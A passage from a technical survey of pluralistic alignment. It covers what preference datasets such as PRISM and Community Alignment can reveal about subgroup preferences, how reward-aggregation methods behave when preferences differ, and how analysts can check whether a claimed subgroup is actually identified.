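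PRISM and Community Alignment both exceed that number. In PRISM, 1,500 people born in 75 countries filled in a survey about themselves, and most then talked to language models about topics of their choice. They rated up to four responses to their first prompt and two to each later one, using a slider with a hidden scale from 1 to 100. An analyst can turn these scores into rankings, including ties. Meta's Community Alignment dataset has 3,603 annotators in five countries, who chose the best of four responses each time. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) describes its design. The paper's February 2026 version includes a second wave of data, which targeted groups underrepresented in the first.

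Three other datasets have several people judge the same text. DICES contains ratings of whether a chatbot conversation is safe, MultiPref has four annotators compare each pair of responses, and in OpenAI's collective alignment data, about 1,000 people rank sets of four responses.

| Dataset | Recorded about the annotator | Answers linked by person | Responses per question | People per prompt | Routes to subgroups |
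|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Nothing | No | 2 | 1 | Mixture restrictions |
| Chatbot Arena (2023 release) | User ID | Yes, 2 or 3 on average | 2 | Usually 1 | Mixture restrictions, with a little help from linked answers |
| DICES | Age, gender, ethnicity, country | Yes, hundreds | 1, rated for safety | 60 or more | Labels and covariates, for safety judgements only |
| MultiPref | Crowdworker or expert | Yes | 2 | 4 | Linked answers; labels for expertise |
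| PRISM | Demographics, stated preferences, self-description | Yes, median 19 | Up to 4, then 2 | 1 | Labels, covariates and linked answers, all with a model of rewards |
| Community Alignment | Age, gender, ethnicity, education, politics, country | Yes, median 67 | 4 | 10 or more for 2,582 prompts | Labels, covariates, linked answers and four-way choices |
| OpenAI collective alignment | Demographics | Yes | 4, ranked | Several | Labels, covariates, linked answers and rankings |

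The last column lists what the recorded data make possible in principle, but some of the mathematical conditions from earlier sections still fail. The three-way tables that separate subgroups without a reward model need many people to answer the same three questions, and ten people per prompt is too few. Choices among four responses satisfy the first condition of the theorem by Fox and colleagues, but the theorem also requires people's preferences to be independent of the prompts they see. Community Alignment's annotators wrote every prompt after the first turn of a conversation and some of the first prompts, so independence is plausible only for prompts the researchers supplied. The designs of PRISM and Community Alignment also don't include asking an annotator the same question more than once, which would measure persistent disagreement directly.

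### Responses that are too similar

A dataset can have all the necessary columns and still provide little evidence about a preference if its responses hardly differ in the relevant feature. Zhang, Milli and colleagues studied this problem using two dimensions from the World Values Survey, which contrast traditional with secular-rational values and survival with self-expression values. They drew sets of four responses to everyday prompts from each of 21 language models. On average, only 15% of the sets contained a response that leaned towards traditional values, and 30% contained one that leaned towards survival values.

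They then tested whether a model could learn these preferences from PRISM's prompts and responses. They replaced the human ratings with choices made by GPT-4o, which they told to prefer one kind of value throughout. This amounts to a single subgroup with a known preference and a label on every comparison. After DPO training, an 8-billion-parameter model beat its original version in only 53% to 63% of comparisons, depending on the value, where 50% means no change. The same GPT-4o judge labelled the data and scored the results, so a mismatch between the training labels and the evaluation can't explain the weak learning.

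Asking one model to write four responses "that represent diverse values" worked much better. With those responses, the trained model won 70% to 96% of comparisons. Zhang, Milli and colleagues used this technique to build Community Alignment. They call it negatively correlated sampling because including one kind of response makes similar ones less likely. They tested its benefits only on these two dimensions, so a subgroup that differs in some other way, such as how much humour it likes, might still see few responses that reveal the difference.

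### A 5% subgroup in numbers

A subgroup that makes up 5% of Community Alignment's annotators has about 180 members. If they answered as often as everyone else, they supplied about 11,700 of the 233,319 choices, spread thinly over a very large number of prompts.

A prompt with ten annotators will have, on average, 0.5 from a subgroup that makes up 5% of the annotators. There is a 60% chance that no member answered and only a 9% chance that two or more did. Even if all ten annotators belonged to the subgroup, the 95% margin of error for a rate near 50% would be 31 percentage points. A typical shared prompt therefore has too few annotators to show what a 5% subgroup prefers on it. The researchers wrote only 1,146 shared prompts before translating them, so the total of 2,582 appears to include translations as separate prompts. A subgroup of Americans would have seen only the English versions.

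Pooling all prompts allows broader questions, such as how often members choose the longest response. If the 11,700 answers were independent, the margin of error would be at most 0.9 points. But each member gave about 65 answers, and someone who likes long responses will tend to choose them repeatedly. If ρ is the correlation between two answers from the same person and m is the number of answers per person, the variance grows by a factor of

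1 + (m − 1)ρ

With ρ at 0.1, the factor is 7.4 and the margin rises to 2.5 points. Unlimited answers from the same 180 people would reduce the margin only to 2.3 points, so a developer who wants more precision needs more members of the subgroup.

| Subgroup | People | Answers | Margin if answers were independent | Margin with a correlation of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of Community Alignment | 180 | 11,700 | 0.9 points | 2.5 points |
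| Very right-leaning Americans in Community Alignment | 37 | 2,500 | 2.0 points | 5.4 points |
| 5% of PRISM | 70 | 1,360 | 2.7 points | 4.5 points |

(The second row assumes that each person gave the median of 67 answers. The third counts only the 1,396 PRISM participants who held conversations.)

Wu and Bodhwani (2026) warn in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* that an estimate for people of a given age, gender and religion may rest on far fewer respondents than an estimate for age and gender alone. For example, dividing the 37 very right-leaning Americans by gender would leave at least one group with fewer than 20 people.

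Another problem with the PRISM figure is that participants chose their own topics. Kirk and colleagues found that women and non-binary people discussed gender and LGBTQ+ issues more often than men did, and that older people discussed elections and travel more often than younger people. A difference in how often two groups prefer long responses could therefore reflect what they asked about. Some participants did ask nearly the same question. In one cluster of prompts, seven religious and seven non-religious people asked whether God exists, and their ratings still differed. But a sample of 14 people would include fewer than one member of a 5% subgroup on average.

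An analyst could also estimate which language model a subgroup likes best, even though its members read different texts, because PRISM used 21 models and the average participant rated 14 of them. But when Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew samples of 100 people, the rankings were so noisy that the top ten models were hard to separate. Rankings from a subgroup of 70 would be at least as noisy. They also wouldn't show which qualities of a model the subgroup likes.

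### What annotators disagree about

Larger samples would help only if the disagreement comes from differences between groups of people. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, sorted the causes of disagreement in preference data into ten categories, in four classes:

- *Task underspecification*: the prompt has more than one reasonable interpretation, and each response follows a different one.
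- *Response style*: annotators have different tastes in matters such as length and formatting.
- *Refusals*: annotators disagree about whether a model should have refused a request, or about which of two refusals is better.
- *Errors*: one or both responses contain mistakes, and annotators notice or weigh them differently.

The researchers developed the taxonomy by reading 100 randomly chosen disagreements from each of MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Three of them then independently classified another 50 from each dataset to check whether their classifications matched. Most disagreements came from causes such as underspecification and response style.

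This doesn't mean most disagreement is noise. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) reserves that word for disagreement due to inattention, unclear guidelines or other mistakes, and treats disagreement rooted in beliefs and experience as signal. Disagreement over underspecified prompts doesn't fit either description well. Suppose someone asks for "something for my cousin's wedding", and one response is a speech and the other a message for a card. Two annotators can disagree without either making a mistake, and without wanting different things in general. A mixture model might divide them into people who like speeches and people who like cards, but the user who wrote the prompt wants one or the other, so the language model should ask which.

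Preferences about style are more likely to be stable. Someone who prefers short answers on one question may well prefer them on other questions, and a subgroup model could use that. But the subgroups would then differ in the length of answer they like rather than in their politics or moral values, so the model may not help a developer who hopes to learn how conservatives and liberals differ.

The taxonomy classifies pairs of responses rather than people, so it can't show how much of the disagreement is between stable groups. That would require linking each annotator's answers to see whether the same annotators keep taking the same side. The sources of disagreement can also overlap. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), which classifies disagreement by whether it comes from the data, the task or the annotator, points out that people from different groups may consistently interpret an ambiguous text in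 different ways. Ambiguity would then produce lasting differences between groups.

Mixing different kinds of disagreement also makes real subgroups harder to find. Suppose 40% of contested pairs differ mainly in length. Half of annotators choose the longer response in these pairs 80% of the time, and the other half choose it 20% of the time. On the other 60% of pairs, each annotator interprets the prompt one of two ways at random. If answers are coded as +1 and −1, the covariance between one person's answers to two different length pairs is 0.36. For two contested pairs chosen at random, it is 0.4² × 0.36 ≈ 0.06, because the answers covary only when both pairs differ mainly in length. Detecting the smaller covariance takes roughly 39 times as many people. Sorting pairs by the cause of disagreement before fitting a subgroup model would avoid much of this loss.

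Disagreement over values also doesn't necessarily follow the groups that datasets record. Zhang, Milli and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person chose among four responses to each of 20 everyday prompts. For most prompts, the responses differed along one of the two value dimensions. Preferences varied widely within every country, but the two dimensions did not explain differences between countries. A country label would therefore miss most of the variation in the survey.

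The survey doesn't establish that there are distinct camps within countries either. People's average scores formed a single hump around the balanced position. If each score averages about seven answers, each worth 0, 0.5 or 1, people choosing at random would have a mean score of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.15. About a third of them would score below 0.35 or above 0.65 by chance. This much noise could also blend two moderately different camps into a single hump. The survey linked each person's answers, so an analyst could separate lasting differences from chance by checking whether people who lean one way on half of the prompts lean the same way on the other half.

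### The limits on collecting features

Recruiting is a large part of the cost of better data. PRISM paid participants £9 an hour, and its recruitment cost about £14,850, or £9.90 per person. As calculated earlier, a margin of five points on one pair requires 385 independent answers. At PRISM's price per person, finding 385 members of a 5% subgroup by recruiting at random would cost about £76,000, compared with £3,800 if the recruiter could invite only members. But some groups are too small for either approach. Prolific, the platform PRISM used, had only 310 fluent English speakers in Israel.

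Quotas don't guarantee that enough people from each group will take part. Community Alignment gave its recruiting company target distributions for age, gender, ethnicity and education, and paid annotators $28 to $90 an hour. Even so, 69% of the Indian annotators were men. Many people over 55 had trouble with the annotation software and needed help by video call. Community Alignment also had to drop education from its balanced subsets, partly because the instructions were in English, which excluded many less-educated people outside the United States.

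Some annotators decline to answer questions about themselves. Among Community Alignment's 672 American annotators, 18.3% preferred not to state their ethnicity. Among its Italian annotators, 18.3% declined to give their political orientation and another 30.7% said they didn't think of themselves in those terms, so nearly half have no recorded position on the left-right scale.

Missing labels can make a subgroup's preferences very uncertain. About 80 of the American annotators said they were Black, and about 123 didn't state their ethnicity. Suppose all of them compared the same two responses, and A won 60% of the time in the first group and 50% in the second. If the Black annotators in the second group were exactly those who chose B, A's win rate among all Black annotators would be about 34%. If they were exactly those who chose A, it would be about 77%. Narrowing this range requires an assumption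 about who declines to answer. Usually they are assumed to resemble those who disclose, but people who decline because they distrust the researchers may also have different views about what a chatbot should say.

The categories can also differ between countries. Where official data on ethnicity were limited, Community Alignment used substitutes such as language or immigration status. For France, its ethnicity column records whether someone is an immigrant, and for Italy, whether they are a foreign national. An analyst who pools this column across countries would combine groups with little in common.

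The law restricts some of the features developers most want. Article 9 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally prohibits processing data that reveal a person's ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, or trade union membership. It also covers data about health, sex life and sexual orientation, as well as genetic and some biometric data. Exceptions include explicit consent and, under certain legal safeguards, scientific research. Article 9 doesn't list age, gender, country or education, but they are still personal data under the GDPR.

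Inferring a sensitive feature instead of asking about it may not avoid the restriction. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that Article 9 of the GDPR also covers data that indirectly reveal sensitive information. If a company links someone's answers about abortion and prayer and assigns that person to a latent "traditional" subgroup, the assignment may itself be sensitive data. Replacing names with ID numbers doesn't put the data outside the GDPR if someone could still connect the numbers to people.

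The detail that makes a preference dataset useful also makes its participants easier to identify. PRISM's participants discussed abortion, religion, workplace disputes and intimate relationships, and the published data link these conversations to age, ethnicity, religion and country. More than 20 countries of birth have only one participant each. Kirk and colleagues obtained consent, checked for names and contact details, and prohibited users of the dataset from trying to identify anyone, but they acknowledge that the risk remains. They also offer to remove people's data on request, but they can't delete copies that others have already downloaded.

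Asking annotators what kind of responses they like is less intrusive than asking about their religion, but their answers don't always match their choices. Before their conversations, PRISM's participants rated how important qualities such as factuality, creativity and safety were in a language model. Afterwards, they rated how much each had mattered in choosing their favourite response. The two sets of ratings were only weakly correlated. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the topic, the available models or the design of the task may explain the gap. Until researchers know why the ratings differ, an analyst can't assume that someone who asks for blunt advice on a form will also choose it in a conversation.

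## Which alignment decisions need within-subgroup preferences?

If the same policy is best for two populations, a developer doesn't need to know which one is real. Whether the same policy is best for both depends on the objective, so a quantity that the data don't identify can be essential for one decision and irrelevant to another.

### The average reward

Suppose a developer wants a single policy with the highest average reward across users, minus the usual penalty for moving away from the reference model. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) shows that the best policy depends on users' rewards only through their mean. If rewards are weighted sums of features, the developer needs the mean weight on each feature and nothing else about the subgroups.

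The win rates contain this mean. The logistic curve has a slope of 1/4 at zero, so for two responses with a small feature difference v,

P(v) ≈ 1/2 + (b̄·v)/4

where b̄ is the population's mean list of weights. The slope of the win rate at a tie is a quarter of the mean weight, whatever the subgroups are. The mean is therefore identified even when the subgroups are not.

In the earlier example, two populations have identical win rates. In one, 70% of people give bluntness a weight of 2 and 30% give it −2. In the other, 40% give it 2 and 60% give it 0. The mean weight is 0.8 in both, so a developer who maximises average reward can treat the two populations alike.

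When two responses differ more, the one with the lower average reward can win most comparisons. Suppose 60% of people mildly dislike bluntness, with a weight of −1, and 40% like it strongly, with a weight of 3. The mean weight is 0.6, so bluntness raises the average reward. The blunter response wins 52.8% of the time when the two differ in bluntness by 0.2 units and 54.2% when they differ by 1 unit, but only 42.8% when they differ by 3 units. At 3 units, nearly everyone chooses according to their own taste, so the larger group wins even though its preference is milder.

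The result needs observations of near-ties, and a precise estimate from near-ties takes many answers. A developer can estimate the mean weight by multiplying the win rate's distance from 50% by four and dividing by the contrast. In the 70/30 population, a contrast of 1 unit gives 0.61 instead of 0.8, because the curve has begun to flatten. A contrast of 0.25 gives 0.78, but a standard error of 0.04 then takes about 40,000 answers, compared with 2,300 at 1 unit. The result also requires people to notice small differences. Someone who overlooks a slight change in tone answers at random near a tie, even if they care a lot about tone.

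A second assumption is that noise is comparable across people. In the 60/40 population, the people who like bluntness might care no more than those who dislike it, but answer three times as consistently. Their true weight would then be 1 and the true mean −0.2, but every win rate would be the same. The slope identifies the mean of each person's weight divided by that person's noise. Treating it as the average of how much people care assumes that equally consistent answers reflect equally strong feelings.

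Linearity matters less, because if a developer can edit a response gradually from gentle to blunt, the win rate for each small edit gives that edit's average gain. These gains add up to the average gain from the whole change.

### The worst-off subgroup and personalisation

Other objectives separate the two populations. MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty and colleagues proposed in 2024, maximises the reward of the worst-off group. To compare groups, set everyone's reward for their favourite tone to 0, so that the worst-off are those who fall furthest short of what they wanted. This is also the idea behind the min-max regret training that accompanies EM-DPO. For a blunt and a gentle response that differ by 1 unit:

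| | 70% for, 30% opposed | 40% for, 60% indifferent |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt response's win rate | 65.2% | 65.2% |
| Average reward of blunt minus gentle | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Largest shortfall if every answer is blunt | 2 | 0 |
| Best policy for the worst-off | Blunt half the time | Always blunt |
| Average gain from giving each user their favourite instead of always blunt | 0.6 | 0 |

A developer has a good reason to build a tone setting for the first population but not for the second. Anonymous comparisons can't show the developer which population it has, no matter how many it collects.

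This pattern arises because, as shown earlier, win rates depend only on net support. Net support determines the average weight, but not averages that ignore the direction of a preference. The gain from personalising a choice between two responses is half of E|d| − |E[d]|, where d is a person's reward gap, and E|d| is an average that ignores direction. The variance of the reward gap is 3.36 in the first population and 0.96 in the second. Shirali and colleagues prove more generally that the standard type of estimator, which minimises an average loss, cannot consistently recover this variance from anonymous data.

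Subgroup labels alone aren't enough to apply a max-min objective either. Shirali and colleagues found that, under mild conditions, weighted sums are the only way of combining subgroup rewards that ranks the responses identically for every set of rewards that fits the preferences. Adding a constant to a subgroup's rewards doesn't change the preferences they imply, so a developer with a max-min objective must choose each subgroup's zero point, as the table does, and justify that choice on grounds other than the preference data.

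Nash welfare, which multiplies people's rewards, is a milder egalitarian objective. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, compare a response worth 2 to everybody with one worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the other half. The average rewards are equal, but Nash welfare favours the first response. Their survey concludes that one comparison per annotator isn't enough to make such a choice, but two are enough under suitable structural conditions.

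### What a single fitted reward returns

Although near-ties identify the mean reward, standard training doesn't estimate it. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when *hidden context* varies across a dataset, a single Bradley-Terry reward ranks responses by their *Borda count*, the average probability of beating a randomly drawn alternative. Hidden context is anything that affects an annotator's choice but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity.

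The proof is short if each response can have its own reward. At the minimum of the loss, the model's average predicted win rate for response A must equal A's actual average win rate, which is its Borda count, because otherwise changing A's reward would improve the fit. The predicted rate rises with A's reward, so a response with a higher Borda count must have a higher reward.

The difference matters when a minority has much more at stake. In Siththaranjan and colleagues' hypothetical example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from mostly high-income students, who would rather not read about Pell Grants, an American aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to leave the grants out. This spares most users a small inconvenience, but low-income students miss information they need to afford college.

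Borda count can also favour a response that nobody likes much. Shirali and colleagues consider three equally common types of user who read summaries:

| Type | Reward for short | Reward for medium | Reward for long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes long summaries | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Likes short summaries | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Slightly prefers medium | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest average reward but beats each of the others 50.3% of the time, so a single fitted reward ranks it first.

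The ranking also depends on how often each alternative appears in the dataset. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, raising a third response's frequency from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two, even with unlimited data and no change in anyone's preferences. To see how common this is, they estimated the rewards of political groups from 1,519 questions in Pew Research Center surveys. Changing the frequency of the alternatives could alter the Borda ranking for 306 questions and the top choice for 136. These figures depend on a model that converts survey answers into rewards, so they indicate that the problem isn't confined to contrived cases, but they don't measure how often it affects chatbots.

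Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that the fitted ranking matches the average if people's departures from the mean are independent across responses and have the same distribution for every response. Polarising responses violate this condition. Some developers reduce each pair to a majority vote before training. According to Halpern and colleagues, the reward then ranks responses by how many majority contests they win. Reducing pairs to majority votes also discards the evidence about the mean, because it records a near-tie of 52% as a unanimous win.

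Distributional preference learning, which Siththaranjan and colleagues propose as a remedy, gives each response a range of possible rewards instead of one. They tested it on HH-RLHF, where some annotators judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without telling the model which criterion applied to each comparison. Responses explained 89% and 77% of the variation in reward for the two parts of the data separately, but 53% for the combined data, so the method detected the conflict between the criteria. A standard reward model preferred the harmful response to a jailbreak prompt, one designed to elicit harmful answers, 25% of the time. Judging responses by the low end of their reward range reduced this to 13%, with slightly lower accuracy on helpfulness.

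The estimated range is useful as a warning, but it doesn't describe subgroups. The method assumes that the two rewards in a comparison are independent draws from their ranges. Because the 70/30 and 40/60 populations produce the same win rates, the method would return the same ranges for both.

### How much average welfare can be lost

Gölz and colleagues measure the loss from relying on comparisons by *distortion*, the worst-case ratio of the highest achievable average utility to the trained policy's average utility. Each person assigns each response a utility between 0 and 1 and prefers A to B with probability σ(η(u_A − u_B)), where η measures how decisive people are. At η = 5, someone picks a response worth 1 over a response worth 0 in 99.3% of comparisons.

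Their lower bound comes from a population that no method can decipher. With η at 5, let 2.5% of people value one special response at 1 and the rest at 0. Everyone else values the special response at 0 and all the others at 0.01. The minority's strong preference balances the majority's faint one, so every win rate is 50%. The special response has 2.5 times the average utility of any other, but with only one comparison per person a method can do no better than guess which response it is. As the number of responses grows, the unavoidable distortion approaches

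D = (η/2) × (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η))

| Method | Distortion if the policy may choose any response | Value at η = 5 | Distortion if the policy must stay near the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per person | At least D | 2.5 | At least D |
| Nash learning from human feedback | D | 2.5 | D |
| RLHF and DPO | More than D, at most D² | Between 2.5 and 6.4 | At least exponential in η, and unlimited for some ways of sampling pairs |

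Nash learning skips the reward model and searches for a policy whose responses win at least half the time, on average, against any other policy's. RLHF does worse when the policy is kept close to the reference model, because its reward fits common comparisons best. If one response appears in most of the data but the reference model almost never produces it, the policy is left with responses that are rarer in the data, which the reward may rank wrongly.

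These bounds seem to contradict the result that the mean reward is identified. Shirali and colleagues also prove that the ranking by average reward cannot be learned without annotator information, and Halpern and colleagues explain in their survey that this can happen with only two responses. If the blunt response wins 42.8% of the time, everyone may have a reward gap of −0.29, or 60% may have a gap of −3 and 40% a gap of 9. The average reward is higher for the gentle response in the first case and for the blunt response in the second.

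The theorems assume different data. Gölz and colleagues start from a fixed set of responses, each with its own utility, so each pair gives one point on the win-rate curve. The slope argument uses an open set of feature differences around zero, and therefore the whole curve near a tie. Suppose a developer could write a response 40% of the way from an ordinary response to the special one, and that utilities changed in proportion. This intermediate response would beat the ordinary one 50.45% of the time. That win rate shows that the special response is better on average, although about 49,000 answers are needed for the excess over 50% to be twice its standard error. Without intermediate responses, the bounds of Gölz and colleagues apply. The slope argument also needs noisy choices. If everyone always picked the response they valued more, win rates would show how many people prefer a response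 but not how strongly. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method could then recover the ranking by average reward for every population. The bounds in the table don't cover that case, in which Borda count's distortion has no upper limit.

### What annotator information adds to a single policy

Shirali and colleagues show how far two linked answers go towards the average reward. DPO in effect treats the average of σ(d) as if it were σ of the average gap. Their correction adds the next term of the expansion:

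E[σ(d)] ≈ σ(E[d]) + ½ σ″(E[d]) × Var(d)

where σ″ measures the curvature of the logistic function. In the 60/40 population at a contrast of 1 unit, σ of the average gap is 0.646, the corrected value is 0.518 and the true win rate is 0.542. The developer can estimate the variance approximately from pairs of answers by the same person, without assigning anyone to a subgroup. In a small simulation with three user types, ordinary DPO favoured compromise responses that were not the best on average, and the corrected version favoured the right ones.

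A direct method can learn the optimal policy exactly if every type answers every pair. For types of equal size that follow the Bradley-Terry model, the odds that all of them choose A rather than all choosing B are e raised to the sum of their reward gaps, so dividing the logarithm of these odds by the number of types gives the average gap. The method trains only on pairs where all types agree. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any loss that trains a policy directly and converges on the optimal policy must ignore every pair with a disagreement, provided the responses enter the loss only through the policy's probabilities. If ten types were each equally likely to choose either response, they would all agree on an average of one pair in 512.

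They tested the method by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B, an open-weight language model from Meta, on comparisons relabelled by simulated users who liked long, short or medium-length text. The trained policy ranked 71.7% of test pairs in the same order as the true average reward, compared with 67.4% for DPO on anonymous labels. The simulation redrew each type's answer until all three agreed, so it discarded no pairs, but a developer with real annotators would have to discard many. The developer could use all the answers by fitting a reward to each type and averaging the rewards, but that requires each subgroup's preferences.

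### Matching the aggregate split

Some methods try to preserve disagreement without finding out who disagrees. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) train a weighted set of reward functions, each of which can steer its own policy. The set is *pairwise calibrated* if, for every pair of responses A and B, the total weight of the functions that prefer A equals the share of annotators who prefer A. If 70% choose the blunt response, functions with 70% of the weight should rank it higher.

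The set can be small. If every annotator has a consistent ranking, using the rankings of k randomly drawn annotators gives an expected squared error of at most 1/(4k), so 25 annotators are enough for an expected squared error of 0.01. Halpern and colleagues prove that a set of functions whose size is proportional to 1/ε can achieve a squared error of ε. They also prove that finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally intractable in general, so they add functions one at a time, training each on the error that remains. Training requires several annotators per pair, because a single answer gives little information about how annotators split on that pair.

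On four datasets, including MultiPref and HelpSteer2, two to four reward functions predicted the splits better than the best possible single function, and improvement slowed after about six. But on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, two functions that had learned nothing from the data would also have beaten that single function, which gives the majority's choice a predicted share of 100% on every pair. Any reward function and its exact reverse, weighted equally, together predict 50% on every pair. Their squared error is lower than the single function's whenever the average majority is below 75%, and the average was 63% in MultiPref and 74% in HelpSteer2.

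Halpern and colleagues state that the true distribution of preferences cannot be recovered and that they want any calibrated set, not the real one. The method can therefore guarantee that the mixture as a whole reproduces the population's splits, but not that any function in it represents a real person. Even if all annotators are torn, a calibrated set must contain functions that contradict each other. Calibration on pairs also does not determine first choices. In the earlier example of two populations with 60% on every pair, fitting a set to the win rates might give users policies that favour a and c when the real first choices are a and b.

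Removing outliers can also remove a real minority's preferences. Halpern and colleagues prove that a developer can remove functions that disagree unusually often with the population with only a limited loss of calibration. This protects users from extreme policies, but if one of those functions represented a 5% subgroup, removing it would change the predicted splits by only about five percentage points.

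### Working with every population that fits

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* starts from the set of populations that could have produced the win rates. It assumes everyone has a strict ranking and groups people by first choice. People who rank a response first prefer it to every alternative, so their share can't exceed u, the response's lowest win rate. The policy produces each response with probability proportional to its u.

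In the same example, a beats b, b beats c and a beats c, each 60% of the time. The lowest win rates are 0.6 for a, 0.4 for b and 0.4 for c:

| Response | Upper limit on first choices | Policy | True first choices, population 1 | True first choices, population 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 60% | 42.9% | 60% | 60% |
| b | 40% | 28.6% | 0% | 40% |
| c | 40% | 28.6% | 40% | 0% |

The limits add up to 1.4, so in both populations every group's favourite appears at least 1/1.4 = 71% as often as it would under proportional representation. However, the policy also gives a response that nobody ranks first 28.6% of the time. The guarantee weakens as the number of responses, M, grows. No method that uses only pairwise data can guarantee more than 2/M of the proportional share for every population, which is 20% for ten responses.

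The method also limits what a group can gain by misreporting its preferences. A group with share w can't push its favourite's probability above (w + 1)/2. For a group of 10%, that limit is still 55%.

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* tested the policy on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. The policy chose the worst-served group's favourite 49% as often as the group's share warranted, compared with 0% under RLHF and Nash learning. But its choices won only 60% of comparisons with randomly chosen films, compared with 78% for RLHF. When the researchers fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter language model for simulated users divided among ten favourite colours, the worst-served group received 9% of its proportional share, compared with 0% under DPO. In a test on expertise, the difference was smaller, at 14% and 13%, but a language model classified the responses, which added noise.

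The policy is proportional only across many answers. It doesn't know who is asking, so someone who wants gentle advice gets it no more often than anyone else does. Proportionality also depends on users having strict rankings. In both populations from the table of blunt and gentle answers, the blunt response wins 65.2% of the time, so the policy would give gentle answers to 34.8% of requests. If 30% of users want gentleness, that is close to their share. If 60% are indifferent and the rest want bluntness, more than a third of the answers have a tone that nobody prefers.

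## How can a claim about a subgroup's preferences be checked?

Suppose a paper fits a mixture of two Bradley-Terry subgroups to anonymous comparisons and reports that a minority of annotators doesn't care whether advice is blunt or gentle. The low training loss and good held-out accuracy it cites as evidence don't support this claim, because two models that predict the same win rate on every pair have the same expected loss and accuracy on any pooled data, however different their subgroups are.

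For example, suppose the dataset has four pairs of responses, which differ by 1, 2, 3 and 4 units of bluntness, and the blunter response wins 63.9%, 72.8%, 77.2% and 78.9% of the time. Two populations fit these rates exactly:

| Solution | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Opposed minority | 80%, with a weight of 1 on bluntness | 20%, with a weight of −1 |
| Indifferent minority | 60%, with a weight of 1 on bluntness | 40%, with a weight of 0 |

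On the pair with the largest contrast, a model that always predicts that the blunter response wins is right 78.9% of the time in both populations. In the population where the minority is indifferent, the model correctly predicts half of the minority's choices. In the population where the minority is opposed, it correctly predicts 98.2% of the majority's choices and 1.8% of the minority's. A held-out test set can't distinguish the two populations because it mixes the groups in the same proportions as the training set.

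More detailed measures of pooled fit have the same limitation. Both solutions are perfectly calibrated by the standard of Halpern and colleagues, which compares predicted and actual splits on each pair. The explained-variance diagnostic of distributional preference learning, also covered in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), can't show which minority is real either.

### Do the win rates respond to the parameters?

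One check asks whether a small change in the fitted subgroups would change the predicted win rates. The analyst computes the Jacobian, a table of derivatives with one row per pair and one column per parameter. In the example, the parameters are the majority's share w, the majority's weight b₁ and the minority's weight b₂. For a contrast of t, the row contains

∂P/∂w = σ(b₁t) − σ(b₂t), ∂P/∂b₁ = w t σ′(b₁t), ∂P/∂b₂ = (1 − w) t σ′(b₂t)

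where σ′ is the slope of the logistic function. The rank of the table is the number of independent directions in which the parameters move the win rates. According to *Parameter Redundancy and the Existence of Maximum Likelihood Estimates in Log-linear Models* (2019), the rank equals the number of parameters, or combinations of them, that the data can estimate.

The singular values of the table measure how strongly the win rates respond to different combinations of parameter changes. If the smallest is zero, some combination has no first-order effect on any win rate. This happens at the solution with the opposed minority, because the logistic curve is equally steep at t and −t. The column for b₁ is therefore four times the column for b₂ in every row, and the rank is 2 instead of 3. Changing the majority's weight from 1 to 0.9, the minority's from −1 to −0.6 and the majority's share from 80%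 to 79.4% would move no win rate by more than 0.2 percentage points.

At the solution with the indifferent minority, the rank is 3, but identification is weak because the smallest singular value is 0.018 and the largest is 0.98. *Sloppy models can be identifiable* (2014) mentions a rule of thumb based on the eigenvalues of the Fisher information matrix, which describes how precisely the data determine the parameters. A model counts as "sloppy" if the smallest eigenvalue is less than about a thousandth of the largest. But there is no clear cutoff, and a small ratio doesn't prove that a parameter is unidentified. The ratio also depends on each parameter's units.

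Standard errors are easier to interpret. For n answers on each pair, the information matrix is

I = Σ n J_i J_iᵀ / [p_i (1 − p_i)]

where J_i is the row for pair i, written as a column, and p_i is its win rate. The diagonal of the inverse gives the variances. With 10,000 answers on each of the four pairs, the standard error is 0.14 for the minority's weight but only 0.03 for the population's mean weight. Preston, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025), in *Think before you fit*, a guide to identifiability in biological models, make the general point that data can determine a combination of parameters well without determining each one. An analyst should therefore compute the standard error of the particular quantity that a paper makes a claim about.

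For a large neural reward model, the rank over all its weights is of little use, because many weights can change without changing any reward. It makes more sense to freeze the shared features and run the check on the weights that each subgroup gives to them.

Citing a published identification condition is not always a safe substitute for this calculation. *Identifiability of Latent Class Models with Covariates* (Ouyang and Xu, 2021) showed that conditions proposed in 2004 to guarantee that no other solution lies nearby were necessary but not sufficient.

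The Jacobian's main limitation is that it describes only the neighbourhood of one solution. A team that found only the solution in which the minority is indifferent would find that the Jacobian has full rank there, and would report a weight of 0 with a 95% margin of 0.28. That interval excludes −1, although the solution with a weight of −1 fits the data exactly as well.

### Is there another solution elsewhere?

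To look for distant solutions, the analyst refits the model from many random starting points and keeps the fits whose log-likelihood is within about 2 of the best. The analyst then matches the subgroups across these fits, because their numbering is arbitrary, and compares what each fit implies about the minority. If the minority is opposed in one fit and indifferent in another, the analyst can't claim either.

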